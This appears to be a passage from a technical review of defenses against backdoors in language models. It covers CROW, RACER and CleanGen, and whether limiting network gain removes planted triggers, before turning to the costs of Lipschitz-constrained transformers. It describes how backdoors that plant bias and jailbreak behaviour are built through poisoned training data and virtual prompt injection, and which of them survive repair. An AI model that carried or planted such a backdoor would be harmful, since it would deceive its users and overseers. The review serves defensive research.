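| Weight $\alpha$ | ASR, % | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 0.87 | 3.95 |
| 7 | 0.00 | 3.50 |
| 11 | 0.00 | 3.23 |

Doubling the weight lowered the score by 0.72 points, so the penalty itself does reduce capability. It added little benefit here. Plain fine-tuning had already brought the rate down to 3.1 percent, and CROW's 0.9 percent differs from that by only three or four programs on a test of 164 programming tasks.

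MT-Bench is also poorly suited to detecting the damage expected from a limit on gain, because it doesn't require the model to find one sentence in a long document or carry an exact intermediate result through many steps. Min and colleagues used the programming tasks to count insertions of the planted line, but did not report how many of the repaired models' programs ran correctly.

### Planted backdoors are often fragile

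Many planted backdoors would disappear after almost any further training, so their disappearance is weak evidence for any particular theory. For example, training a model to answer ordinary questions in the voice of a pirate often stops the planted behavior, even though this training is unrelated to the trigger. It can also reduce the model's abilities, sometimes only moderately.

How well a backdoor survives depends on details with no obvious connection to signal propagation, such as the base model, the optimizer used to plant the backdoor, and how the attacker produced the training examples. The direction of these effects sometimes differs between experiments. One of the clearer patterns is that backdoors planted with LoRA are easier to remove than those planted by training all the weights. All 32 models in the main CROW experiments had backdoors planted with LoRA.

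Removal can also be temporary. Some backdoors that had vanished after pirate training came back when the model learned to talk normally again, so the training had suppressed the behavior without erasing it. Others faded early in a fine-tuning run and returned later in the same run. Min and colleagues did not train their repaired models any further, so their results don't show whether CROW erases a backdoor or only suppresses it.

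In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a backdoor that withstood all seven defenses they tried.

### Biased models and lost knowledge

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) tested CROW independently, using its published code and settings. The paper assumes that the attacker builds the model and can therefore poison as much of the training data as they like. Poisoning rates ran from 5 to 100 percent. The planted behavior was a positive or negative bias about abortion, Joe Biden or OpenAI.

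In some of the attacks, the trigger was the subject of the question, such as Biden, rather than a small pattern added to an ordinary question. This difference matters for the theory. In the most effective attack, virtual prompt injection, GPT-4 wrote answers under an instruction to be biased, and the attacker then trained the model on those answers without the instruction. Two other attacks used training data made from Llama's own answers, one with ordinary fine-tuning and one with preference training, in which the model learns to favor one answer over another. The last two used inserted trigger words.

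Das and colleagues had GPT-5-nano rate the negativity of the models' answers from 0 to 1, which gives a graded score rather than an attack success rate. The clean Llama-2-7B scored 0.13. They measured general ability with MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, and the clean model answered 46 percent correctly. The table shows the negative-bias results, averaged over the three subjects and four poisoning rates.

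| Attack on Llama-2-7B | Negativity before | Negativity after CROW | MMLU before, % | MMLU after CROW, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual prompt injection | 0.37 | 0.39 | 46 | 40 |
| Fine-tuning on biased answers | 0.21 | 0.12 | 43 | 32 |
| Preference training | 0.29 | 0.16 | 36 | 29 |
| Several trigger words | 0.21 | 0.15 | 44 | 40 |
| Trigger built from embeddings | 0.22 | 0.19 | 43 | 38 |

CROW worked well against some of these attacks and not at all against virtual prompt injection. The strength of the bias doesn't explain the difference. When all the training data was poisoned, fine-tuning on biased answers produced a negativity score of 0.58 toward OpenAI, and CROW cut it to 0.10. In the same setting, virtual prompt injection produced a weaker bias of 0.49, which rose to 0.58 after CROW.

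Min and colleagues had found the opposite in a similar test. They used virtual prompt injection to plant negative sentiment about Biden at a poisoning rate of 1 percent, and CROW reduced the attack success rate from 38.1 to 0.6 percent. Das and colleagues started at a poisoning rate of 5 percent, where CROW reduced negativity about Biden only from 0.45 to 0.40. The higher rate may have embedded the bias more firmly, but the training procedures and scoring also differed. CROW therefore doesn't reliably remove backdoors in which a subject triggers a negative opinion.

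The losses on MMLU are much larger than one would expect from the MT-Bench scores. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25 percent. The models fine-tuned on biased answers fell from 43 to 32 percent, losing more than half of their margin over guessing. On Llama-2-13B, CROW brought negativity under both tested attacks close to the clean model's level, but MMLU accuracy fell from about 50 percent to between 42 and 44.

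This pattern fits the prediction that a repair on a few hundred ordinary instructions puts at risk knowledge that those instructions don't exercise. It doesn't show that the penalty is the cause, because Das and colleagues didn't run a control with plain fine-tuning at the same learning rate. Five passes through 100 samples at a high learning rate might damage a model's knowledge even without a consistency loss term.

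CleanGen is a defense that replaces a model's suspicious tokens with those of a second, clean model during generation. In a comparison with CROW, it reduced negativity to about 0.13 in nearly every case and kept MMLU near 46 percent. The comparison favored CleanGen, however, because the second model was the original Llama-2, and a defender who has a clean copy of the same model could simply use that copy.

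### Models that also take images

*Not All Tokens Are Equal* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports another test, with a better control. One of the researchers also worked on CROW. They studied three models that accept images as well as text, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, each with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers planted backdoors with triggers in the image, the text or both, at a poisoning rate of 15 percent. The triggers caused either a refusal or a piece of inserted content, and the test covered 36 combinations of model, attack and behavior.

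They repaired each model with 100 clean samples in three ways: plain fine-tuning, a version of CROW that, like the original, averages the consistency loss over all tokens and layers, and their own method, RACER. RACER changes how the loss weights tokens and layers.

| Training on 100 clean samples | Image triggers, mean ASR % | Text or combined triggers, mean ASR % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3 | 99.9 |
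| Plain fine-tuning | 72.7 | 99.8 |
| CROW-style consistency loss | 60.6 | 99.7 |
| RACER | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The CROW-style loss was only slightly better than fine-tuning, and neither worked on text triggers, the kind that CROW had removed from Llama-2. Backdoors were no easier to remove from newer models. On Qwen2.5-VL, the CROW-style loss left the average attack success rate above 94 percent for both behaviors.

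The CROW-style loss probably failed because image tokens outweighed the text in its average. LLaVA turns each image into 576 tokens, while a typical instruction has a few dozen. With 30 text tokens, the text gets only 5 percent of the weight in an average over all tokens. RACER averages the image and text tokens separately and multiplies the text average by 3 or 4. In this example, a multiplier of 4 makes the penalty on each text token about 80 times as strong. The failure is therefore not good evidence that CROW would fail on newer models that handle only text.

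Wei and colleagues added RACER's changes one at a time. With the CROW-style loss, the attack success rate averaged 80 percent over all 36 combinations. Searching for the worst embedding shift in 20 small steps instead of one lowered the rate only to 79 percent. Averaging image and text separately and applying the penalty only to the later layers then lowered it to 48 percent, and adding the extra weight on text lowered it to 1 percent.

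This is the strongest evidence that a consistency penalty can remove backdoors that fine-tuning leaves intact. Changing the penalty while keeping the same samples reduced the backdoor's success rate from 80 to 1 percent. The result also confirms that the penalty's strength at the tokens carrying the trigger matters greatly. A more thorough search for the worst-case shift, which is supposed to stand in for the unknown trigger, added little.

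The results fit less well with the idea that the method works by limiting gain through the whole network. If it did, exempting some layers from the penalty should have weakened it. When RACER penalized all layers, attack success rates averaged 44 percent on LLaVA, 13 percent on Qwen2-VL and 51 percent on Qwen2.5-VL. Exempting the first 10 to 16 layers instead reduced all three to about 3 percent or less. Part of this improvement may again come from a stronger penalty on each remaining layer, since the penalty is averaged over fewer layers.

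Wei and colleagues also compared backdoored and clean models on the same inputs, as Min and colleagues had done. They found that the trigger disrupted consistency mainly in the later layers, whereas in Llama-2 it had done so in the early and middle ones. In the two cases they examined, RACER brought the repaired model's consistency profile close to that of a clean model, while the CROW-style loss left a clear gap. The disruption and the backdoor therefore tend to disappear together, but this doesn't establish which one causes the other to disappear.

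Wei and colleagues also applied the repairs to clean models, which separates the cost of the method from the effects of poisoning. The test was 300 questions about photographs:

| Clean model | Accuracy before, % | After fine-tuning, % | After RACER, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 72.9 | 73.7 | 70.4 |
| Qwen2-VL | 79.4 | 79.9 | 76.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 78.4 | 80.6 | 75.8 |

RACER ended 3 to 5 points below fine-tuning on the same samples. With only 300 questions, a difference this size on one model could be chance, but RACER scored lower on all three models, and its image captions also scored lower than the fine-tuned model's each time.

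## Which sharp computations a bounded network can perform

CROW and RACER lowered benchmark scores, but those losses could come from how they retrain the model. However a network is trained, a bound on gain rules out almost no useful computations for classifiers, but it does limit attention, which has to find particular tokens in a long text.

### Classification costs nothing in principle

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss* that dividing all of a classifier's scores by its Lipschitz constant makes it 1-Lipschitz without changing any decision. The boundary between classes can therefore be as jagged as in an ordinary network. They also prove that for almost any division of the inputs into two classes, some 1-Lipschitz function is positive on one class and negative on the other. One such function is the distance to the boundary, with a minus sign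 on one side, because moving an input by 1 changes this distance by at most 1. When they trained a small 1-Lipschitz network on CIFAR-100 with all the labels replaced by random ones, it reproduced 99.9 percent of those labels, so a bound of 1 does not prevent a network from memorizing isolated facts.

The price reappears in the training loss, which rewards large leads as well as correct answers. Suppose two images from opposite classes are a distance of 1 apart. A 1-Lipschitz network can give them scores of 0.5 and −0.5 at best, which the usual loss converts into a confidence of only 62 percent. Multiplying the scores by a constant $\tau$ before computing the loss solves this problem. (Béthune and colleagues call $\tau$ the temperature.) With $\tau = 20$, the confidence exceeds 99.99 percent. They trained the same 1-Lipschitz image network on CIFAR-10 with different values of $\tau$:

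| $\tau$ | Accuracy, % | Certified accuracy at the usual radius, % |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 40.6 | 37.0 |
| 1 | 51.0 | 43.3 |
| 2 | 56.8 | 44.6 |
| 4 | 62.1 | 42.9 |
| 8 | 62.8 | 30.8 |

In other experiments, a small 1-Lipschitz network with a well-chosen loss reached 88.2 percent. Béthune and colleagues therefore attribute part of the poor reputation of 1-Lipschitz networks to the default $\tau = 1$.

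A low $\tau$ is especially hard on rare cases. In a toy problem where each class had a large cluster of examples and a small one, in proportions of 9 to 1, networks with a low $\tau$ treated the small clusters as noise. A two-point version shows how this depends on rarity. Let a share $1-p$ of the examples lie at one point with the ordinary label, and a share $p$ at a second point, a distance $D$ away, with an exceptional label. Suppose the network is undecided about the exception, with a score of 0 there and $-D$ at the ordinary point. Raising both scores slightly reduces the loss on the exceptions at a rate proportional to $p/2$ and increases the loss on the ordinary examples at a rate proportional to $(1-p)/(1+e^{\tau D})$. Training therefore learns the exception only if

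$$e^{\tau D} > \frac{2}{p} - 3 .$$

For an exception to survive training, the product $\tau D$ has to exceed 5.3 if the exception makes up 1 percent of the examples, 9.9 if it makes up one in 10,000, and 14.5 if it makes up one in a million. A strict bound with a low output scale can thus suppress rare behaviors during training, as the proposal predicts. But the condition distinguishes exceptions only by their rarity and distance, so a backdoor and a useful exception with the same $p$ and $D$ are either both kept or both suppressed. An attacker can also choose a trigger with a larger $D$.

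### What ReLU loses and sorting restores

Even when a suitable 1-Lipschitz function exists, a given architecture may not be able to represent it. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) studied plain stacks of layers in which every matrix has a spectral norm of at most 1 and every activation function is ReLU or something similar. They proved that if the output of such a network has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, the network is linear. The gradient passes backward through all the layers, and no layer can lengthen it, so whatever an inactive ReLU removes is lost. To keep the full length, every unit that affects the output has to stay active on every input, and a ReLU that is always active returns its input unchanged.

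The absolute value function is the simplest function that the constrained network cannot compute. Without constraints, $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. Both weight matrices have a spectral norm of $\sqrt{2}$, and scaling each down to 1 gives only $|x|/2$. Extra layers help, but the theorem implies that no number of them is enough to compute $|x|$ exactly.

Anil and colleagues repair this by replacing ReLU with sorting. Their simplest version, MaxMin, puts the larger number of each pair first:

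$$x \;\to\; \left(\tfrac{x}{\sqrt2},\, -\tfrac{x}{\sqrt2}\right) \;\to\; \left(\tfrac{|x|}{\sqrt2},\, -\tfrac{|x|}{\sqrt2}\right) \;\to\; |x| .$$

The first and last steps use matrices of spectral norm 1, and sorting only rearranges numbers, so nothing shrinks. In tests on cone-shaped functions of 128 to 512 inputs, where the best possible score was 1, ReLU networks scored about 0.5 with three layers and no more than 0.60 with seven. Networks that sorted pairs scored 0.72 to 0.95, and networks that sorted whole layers scored 1.00.

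Anil and colleagues also proved that networks that sort pairs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output, although their proof limits the weights in a slightly different way and does not settle the spectral-norm version. They proved too that if a network with these norm limits has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere, one can set every singular value of its weight matrices to 1 without changing the function. Miyato and colleagues' objection that setting all singular values to 1 destroys information therefore does not apply to such networks. It still applies to functions that should respond weakly to some inputs, which include most useful functions.

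ReLU causes the collapse only in plain stacks. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, use residual layers of the form

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - t\,W^\top \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b),$$

which are 1-Lipschitz if $t$ lies between 0 and $2/\|W\|^2$. For a single number with $W = -1$, $b = 0$ and $t = 2$, this is $x + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which equals $|x|$ exactly. They prove that networks of such layers can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output as closely as desired. Functions that are themselves steeper remain out of reach, such as $x^2$ for inputs above 0.5. Dividing by a constant does not help there, because the value itself matters and not just which class wins.

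### Exact isometry cannot merge inputs

Like $|x|$, a sorting layer merges inputs even though its singular values are 1 almost everywhere. For example, it maps both (1, 2) and (2, 1) to (2, 1). Classification depends on such merging because thousands of different pictures must all get the label "cat".

A layer that preserves every distance exactly cannot map two different inputs to the same output. If its input and output have the same number of dimensions, it can only rotate, reflect and shift, and the same is true of a stack of such layers. With a linear output layer on top, the network is a linear classifier, so it cannot compute whether two bits differ. The inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to one class, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) belong to the other. Each class is a pair of opposite corners of a square, and no straight line separates the two pairs, even after the square is rotated.

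A tiny departure from isometry removes this limit. The layer

$$(x, y) \;\mapsto\; (x,\; y,\; 0.1\,|x-y|)$$

multiplies distances by between 1 and 1.01, and its third coordinate is 0.1 if the bits differ and 0 if they do not. An output weight of 100 turns that into 10 logits, just as the output layer amplifies the weak signal of the $k$-token trigger detector.

### One token among many

Parity, the problem of deciding whether an odd number of bits are 1, extends the two-bit problem to any length. It is hard for transformers for a different reason: attention averages over tokens. Hahn (2019) proved in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* that in a transformer with fixed weights and bounded attention scores, changing any one earlier token changes the last token's final hidden state by at most a constant divided by $n$, the number of tokens.

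The proof goes layer by layer. If all scores lie between $-A$ and $A$, softmax gives no token a weight above $e^{2A}/(n-1)$. Changing one token therefore changes the others only by order $1/n$ in the first layer. In the second layer, each other token attends to the changed token, again with a weight of order $1/n$, and to all the tokens that the first layer changed slightly. The average of changes of order $1/n$ is still of order $1/n$. Each further layer increases the constant, but the effect stays of order $1/n$.

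Flipping any bit in a string reverses its parity. As strings get longer, the hidden states for odd and even strings become nearly identical, and Hahn proved that the model's predictions on a parity task decline to chance. Something similar happens with nested brackets of two kinds, where the model can no longer determine which kind to close.

Hahn stressed that the result is asymptotic. For any fixed maximum length, some transformer solves parity perfectly, but its weights or its number of heads or layers must grow with that length. The result also leaves out LayerNorm. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, constructed a transformer that recognizes parity at every length and used LayerNorm to bring its confidence arbitrarily close to 100 percent. LayerNorm can do this because it rescales tiny differences to a standard size, an amplification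 that a bounded network cannot perform.

### Sensitivity and what training finds

A function that some transformer can compute may still be very hard to learn. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain this difficulty using the function's average sensitivity, which is the average number of bits in a random string that would each change the output if flipped alone.

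| Function of $n$ bits | Average sensitivity |
|---|---|
| Parity | $n$ |
| Whether most bits are 1 | of order $\sqrt n$ |
| The value of the first bit | 1 |
| Whether nine particular bits are all 1 | 0.035 |

"Why Are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?" proves that a transformer needs either large weights or a large gain in LayerNorm to compute a function whose average sensitivity grows faster than $\sqrt{n \log n}$, where $n$ is the input length. For parity, the product of a term for weight size and the average squared LayerNorm gain has to grow roughly like $\sqrt{n/\log n}$. The weight term grows exponentially with the attention weights, so modest weights can satisfy this requirement, and it rules out little for short inputs. A second theorem, about training, shows that on long inputs a transformer that computes a highly sensitive function sits in a very sharp minimum of the loss,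 where tiny changes to its weights ruin the result. This connects sensitivity to inputs with sensitivity to weights, which are different quantities in general.

Hahn and Rofin tested this on strings of 4 to 30 bits, training ten small transformers per function and length. For parity, the loss minimum became steadily sharper as the strings grew. For majority, the first bit and the mean, the minimum was orders of magnitude flatter and barely changed with length. They also trained transformers on part of the truth table of a random 10-bit function. The models' predictions for the rest of the table followed a less sensitive function than the true one.

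After the models had learned parity, weight decay kept shrinking their weights, and LayerNorm's gain rose exponentially at the same time. In a model with LayerNorm, a defense that limits only the weights may therefore move the amplification into LayerNorm.

The nine-bit trigger in the last row of the table has low average sensitivity because on nearly every random string no single bit flip completes or breaks it. Sensitivity is high only on the rare strings that contain the trigger or almost contain it. The theorems therefore explain why parity is hard to learn, but they give no reason to expect training to avoid rare triggers, including backdoors. They also apply only to encoders, in which every token can attend to every other, while most language models let tokens attend only to earlier ones.

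### The retrieval calculation

Many useful tasks need just one token from a long text. Suppose the target's attention score exceeds all the others by a gap $g$, and the other $n-1$ scores are equal. Softmax then gives the target a weight of

$$w = \frac{e^g}{e^g + n - 1}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \ln\frac{w\,(n-1)}{1-w} .$$

Newhouse and colleagues divide attention scores by $d$ instead of $\sqrt{d}$, so queries and keys of unit size give scores between −1 and 1, and any two scores differ by at most 2.

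| Tokens | Gap needed for a weight of 50% | Gap needed for a weight of 90% | Weight with a gap of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 6.9% |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 9.1 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 11.4 | 0.07% |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 16.0 | 0.0007% |

Even the last column is optimistic, because a gap of 2 requires the query to point directly at the target's key and directly away from every other key. If the other keys are orthogonal to the query, the gap is 1, and the weight at 1,000 tokens is 0.27 percent.

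The link to singular values is direct. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that the spread between the highest and lowest scores is at most

$$2\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\|y\|\,\max_i \|x_i\| ,$$

where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$ are the spectral norms of the query and key matrices, $y$ is the hidden state that produces the query, and the $x_i$ are those that produce the keys. Capping the two matrices therefore caps how selectively the head can attend.

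They also measured spreads in two early Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the spread averaged 5.7 over all heads and ranged from 2.3 to 14.8, so every head exceeded the limit of 2. A head with the average spread could give a single token at most 7 percent of its weight, while the head with the largest spread could give it more than 99 percent. A uniform cap would restrict a few highly selective heads most, and those may be the ones that retrieve particular tokens.

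The required gap grows only with the logarithm of $n$. In the best case, multiplying the unit-size scores by 4.6 gives the target 90 percent of the weight at 1,000 tokens, and multiplying them by 8.0 does so at a million. By Newhouse and colleagues' argument, the Lipschitz bound of attention rises by the same factor. If every block in a stack of 32 averaged residual layers had that bound, the bound for the whole stack would be about 29 at 1,000 tokens and 560 at a million. This kind of attention cannot retrieve sharply with a bound of 1, but sharp retrieval does not by itself require an extremely large bound.

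### Remedies for long texts

The same formula applies to ordinary models once the input is long enough. Veličković and colleagues proved that with a finite vocabulary and fixed weights, softmax attention must eventually spread out as the input grows. They trained a head to find the largest of up to 16 items. Its attention was sharp at those sizes but drifted toward uniform as they kept doubling the number of items. Making softmax pick only the top-scoring item would not reliably fix this, because the wrong item may score highest on unfamiliar inputs.

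Several newer remedies multiply the scores by a factor that grows with length. *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention* (2025) uses a multiple of $\log n$. With a gap of 2 and a factor of exactly $\ln n$, the target's weight becomes $n^2/(n^2 + n - 1)$, or 99.9 percent at 1,000 tokens. The gain also rises by that factor, to 6.9 at 1,000 tokens and 13.8 at a million. In *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026), a model without such scaling had limited success finding a planted sentence in texts longer than those it had trained on. A constant factor of 1.5 helped noticeably, and a factor that grew with the logarithm of position worked best.

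Too much sharpening also does harm. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a simplified model in which the critical scale for attention scores is $\log n$, where $n$ is the context length. Well below that scale, all tokens collapse toward one direction, and well above it, each token attends only to itself. Other analyses find $\sqrt{\log n}$ or $(\log n)^2$. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right scale depends on how many competing tokens score close to the maximum. A single cap on attention scores therefore cannot suit every head.

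Another approach is to reduce the number of tokens competing for attention. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures at the million-token scale to this dilution, and studies both restricting attention to selected documents and changing softmax. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) replaces softmax with entmax, a family of functions that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. With sparsemax, a member of this family, a target whose score is at least 1 higher than every other score gets all the weight, whatever the context length. A gap of 2 is then more than enough, so the retrieval limit comes from softmax, not from bounded scores in general.

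But sparsemax also has steep regions. If 1,000 scores are tied, raising half of them by 0.001 and lowering the rest by 0.001 moves half the total weight. Newhouse and colleagues measure distance by the token that changes most, and by that measure sparsemax's gain can grow with the number of tokens.

### Negation, copying, reasoning and refusals

Evaluating a chain of nested negations is the same problem as parity, so Hahn's theorem applies to it without further assumptions. But ordinary sentences rarely contain more than two or three negations. For a single "not" in a long document, the theorem proves only that the word's influence shrinks as the document gets longer, provided scores are bounded. Concluding that a model would then misread the sentence requires a further inference.

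For copying, the weight formula is exact for one attention head with equal competing scores, but the claim that a low weight makes the copy fail is again an inference. At 1,000 tokens and a gap of 2, a target value vector of length 1 contributes 0.0073 to the head's output. If the other 999 value vectors point in random directions in 128 dimensions, they add noise of about 0.003 along the target's direction. That allows a rough guess about whether one known token is present. Identifying which of 32,000 possible tokens to copy is much harder, because the noise would typically match some wrong token with a strength of about 0.011, which is more than the target's 0.0073. More heads and layers could improve both detection and copying. Still, the calculation suggests that bounded attention would harm copying before it stopped a network from detecting a known trigger.

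Multi-step reasoning looks more feasible for a bounded network if the model writes down its steps. Hahn and Rofin prove that simulating a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states, has bounded sensitivity at each step if the model writes out each state. Transformers that wrote the running parity after each bit stayed in flat minima even at lengths of about 300. A bounded language model may be able to reason the same way, but this is an inference, and each step must still retrieve the right earlier result. If each retrieval succeeded 99 percent of the time, all 100 steps of a 100-step problem would succeed only 37 percent of the time. Tasks that a model must solve without written steps can remain highly sensitive. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) gives the example of a graph search in which changing one target token changes the whole answer.

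Hahn's bound applies to any token, including a word that makes a request dangerous or one that triggers a backdoor, although no theorem here deals specifically with refusals. With a gap of 2, either word would get 28 percent of a head's weight in a prompt of 20 tokens and 0.7 percent in a prompt of 1,000. An attacker can repeat the trigger, however, and fifty copies among 1,000 tokens would together get 28 percent again. Someone with a harmful request has no reason to write the dangerous word fifty times. In long prompts, a cap on attention scores could therefore weaken refusals more than backdoors, although none of the studies discussed here tested this.

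## What constraints cost when transformers are trained under them

Training a model under a constraint from the first step avoids the retraining damage that made CROW's effect on capability hard to measure. Newhouse and colleagues trained transformers this way, enforcing a Lipschitz bound throughout training. They started from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small copy of GPT-2 to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, so their baseline is exceptionally well tuned.

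### A transformer without normalization layers

Newhouse and colleagues used the averaged residual connections and the larger attention divisor. They also removed LayerNorm, which has no finite Lipschitz constant, along with the normalization of queries and keys and a cap on the output scores. As the activation function they used GeLU, a smooth relative of ReLU, divided by its steepest slope of 1.1289. After every training step they limited each token embedding to a root-mean-square size of 1, and applied spectral normalization or capping to all the other weight matrices. This kept the gain of each matrix at or near a chosen ceiling. (They compare root-mean-square sizes, so a ceiling of 1 means a spectral norm of $\sqrt{d_{\text{out}}/d_{\text{in}}}$ for a matrix with $d_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $d_{\text{out}}$ outputs.)

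Calculating the guaranteed bound takes two passes through the network. The first finds the largest hidden state that could possibly reach each layer, because attention is steeper for larger inputs. The second multiplies the layers' Lipschitz bounds. The internet-text models have 24 residual connections, so a block with bound $L_{\text{block}}$ multiplies the running total by

$$\tfrac{23}{24} + \tfrac{1}{24} L_{\text{block}} .$$

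The table shows results for models with 145 million parameters. Accuracy is the share of next tokens the model predicts correctly. The Modula baseline is named after the software library for Large and colleagues' design.

| Model | Ceiling per matrix | Guaranteed bound | Training tokens, billions | Accuracy, % | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | none | none | 0.7 | 39.4 | 3.280 | 148,480 |
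| Modula baseline | none | none | 0.7 | 37.4 | 3.491 | 1,464 |
| Spectral normalization | 1 | $10$ | 0.7 | 21.2 | 5.047 | 14 |
| Spectral capping | 8 | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 | 36.5 | 3.567 | 292 |
| Spectral normalization | 8 | $10^{134}$ | 0.7 | 36.2 | 3.582 | 103 |
| Spectral normalization | 16 | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 | 39.5 | 3.280 | 160 |

The model with a bound of 10 typically gives the correct token about one sixth the probability that the speedrun baseline gives it. With a ceiling of 8, the constrained models come close to the Modula baseline on the same amount of text. Matching the speedrun took a ceiling of 16 and four times as many tokens. The constraint may not account for all of that extra training, since Newhouse and colleagues also removed some of the speedrun's other optimizations. Without a ceiling, the same architecture diverged, so some limit on the weights was necessary once the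 normalization layers were gone.

### Where a bound of $10^{264}$ comes from

The formulas allow a rough reconstruction of the bound. A feed-forward block contains two matrices, so with a ceiling of 16 on each, it can stretch a distance by at most $16 \times 16 = 256$. The averaged residual connection reduces this to about 12, so twelve blocks contribute a factor of about $10^{13}$. Nearly all the rest comes from attention, whose bound grows with the square of the hidden state's size. In the worst case, hidden states grow about 50-fold per layer, or by a factor of nearly $10^{19}$ before the last layer.

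On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest entry in any of the model's hidden states was 160, about a thousandth of the baseline's 148,480. The calculation therefore allows for inputs to attention that the model does not produce on ordinary text, and the true Lipschitz constant is probably far below $10^{264}$. But small hidden states don't prove that the gain is small, since two nearby inputs can produce hidden states that are small but far apart. Sampling Jacobian norms, as Khromov and Singh did for image models, would give a better idea of the gain on ordinary text.

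So the fall in accuracy from 39.4 to 21.2 percent comes from requiring a certified bound on the gain, and a network with low actual gain but no certificate might be much more accurate. The model that matches the baseline may still be quite sensitive to some inputs, because its guaranteed bound of $10^{264}$ is too large to rule out any backdoor that anyone would build.

Even if the root-mean-square change in the output scores is guaranteed to be at most 10 times that in the input, a backdoor is still possible. Replacing a token with one that has an orthogonal embedding changes the input by 1.41, so the scores can change by up to 14. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, that could be a change of more than 3,000 in a single score, and a change of 10 is enough for a backdoor. The model loses nearly half its accuracy without gaining a useful guarantee against a one-word trigger.

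Much of that loss may come from attention, since a ceiling of 1 keeps attention scores between −1 and 1, too narrow a range to focus sharply on one token. The range grows with the square of the ceiling, so a ceiling of 3 would allow scores from −9 to 9. That is enough to give one token among a million 90 percent of the weight, although the computed bound would still exceed $10^{25}$. Newhouse and colleagues report no internet-text model with a ceiling between 1 and 8, where results would be most informative about the trade-off.

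The constraints worked better on a tiny model that predicts the next character in Shakespeare's plays. With three layers and a guaranteed bound below 2, it reached 60 percent accuracy and a loss of 1.29. A published baseline with six layers had a loss of 1.47, though it used AdamW and may not have been well tuned. Loosening the bound to about 6 lowered the loss to 1.20. The successful model needed a ceiling of about 2, which allows an attention head to give one of its 256 characters up to 92 percent of the weight. The task also probably needs little long-range retrieval, because the next character depends mostly on the last few.

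A theoretical follow-up, *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, builds attention and feed-forward blocks from small gradient-descent steps that are Lipschitz by construction. It proves that these transformers can approximate any function within a suitable Lipschitz-constrained class. The proof covers only what a constrained transformer can represent, while the NanoGPT results also depend on what the model learns in training and how loose the Lipschitz bound is.

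### Forcing weights to be orthogonal

Hu, Zhang and colleagues ran a closer test of near-isometry in *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (November 2026). They trained language models with 360 million to 3.1 billion parameters, dividing the rows of each weight matrix into blocks and requiring the rows within a block to be orthogonal. Each row kept its own learned length. In the reference models, each block had only one row, so no two rows had to be orthogonal.

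| Rows per block | Added loss, 360 million parameters | Added loss, 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.001 | not reported |
| 32 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 128 | 0.019 | 0.008 |
| 256 | 0.037 | 0.015 |
| 1,024 | 0.155 | 0.057 |

In the smallest model, 1,024 rows make up an entire square matrix. The added loss of 0.155 is equivalent to lowering the probability of every correct token by 14 percent. A different optimizer designed for orthogonal matrices added almost as much loss, 0.142, so the penalty isn't specific to one training method. The penalty is smaller at 1.3 billion parameters, but larger models usually have wider matrices, in which 1,024 rows are a smaller share.

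True near-isometry may reduce capability more than these numbers suggest. When all the rows of a square matrix are orthogonal, its singular values equal the rows' lengths, which were free to differ in these experiments.

The small blocks barely reduce performance, but they also do little to make the matrices isometric. With 32 rows per block, the condition number of the full query and key matrices was typically about 7,000, compared with 7,000 to 10,000 in the reference model and close to 1 for a near-isometric matrix. Better conditioning within blocks didn't lower the loss. Hu, Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned their 3.1-billion-parameter models on commonsense questions, and none of the orthogonal variants differed from the reference by more than 0.4 points. This suggests that mild constraints do little harm, but the comparison didn't include the constraints that hurt performance more.

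Capping only the largest singular value appears to hurt performance much less. Xie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere*, fix the largest singular value of each hidden weight matrix and let the others vary below it. Their 1.7-billion-parameter model reached AdamW's final loss in 19 percent fewer steps, against 12 percent fewer for Muon, though each step took about 11 percent longer than Muon's. It averaged 56.4 percent on eight benchmarks, compared with 55.3 for Muon and 54.8 for AdamW. On LAMBADA, a small test of using context in which a model predicts the last word of a passage, it scored 65.1 percent, about the same as Muon's 65.2.

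However, the method doesn't bound the whole network. Xie, Luo and colleagues keep the normalization layers, whose gain is not limited by any weight matrix, and use ordinary residual sums.

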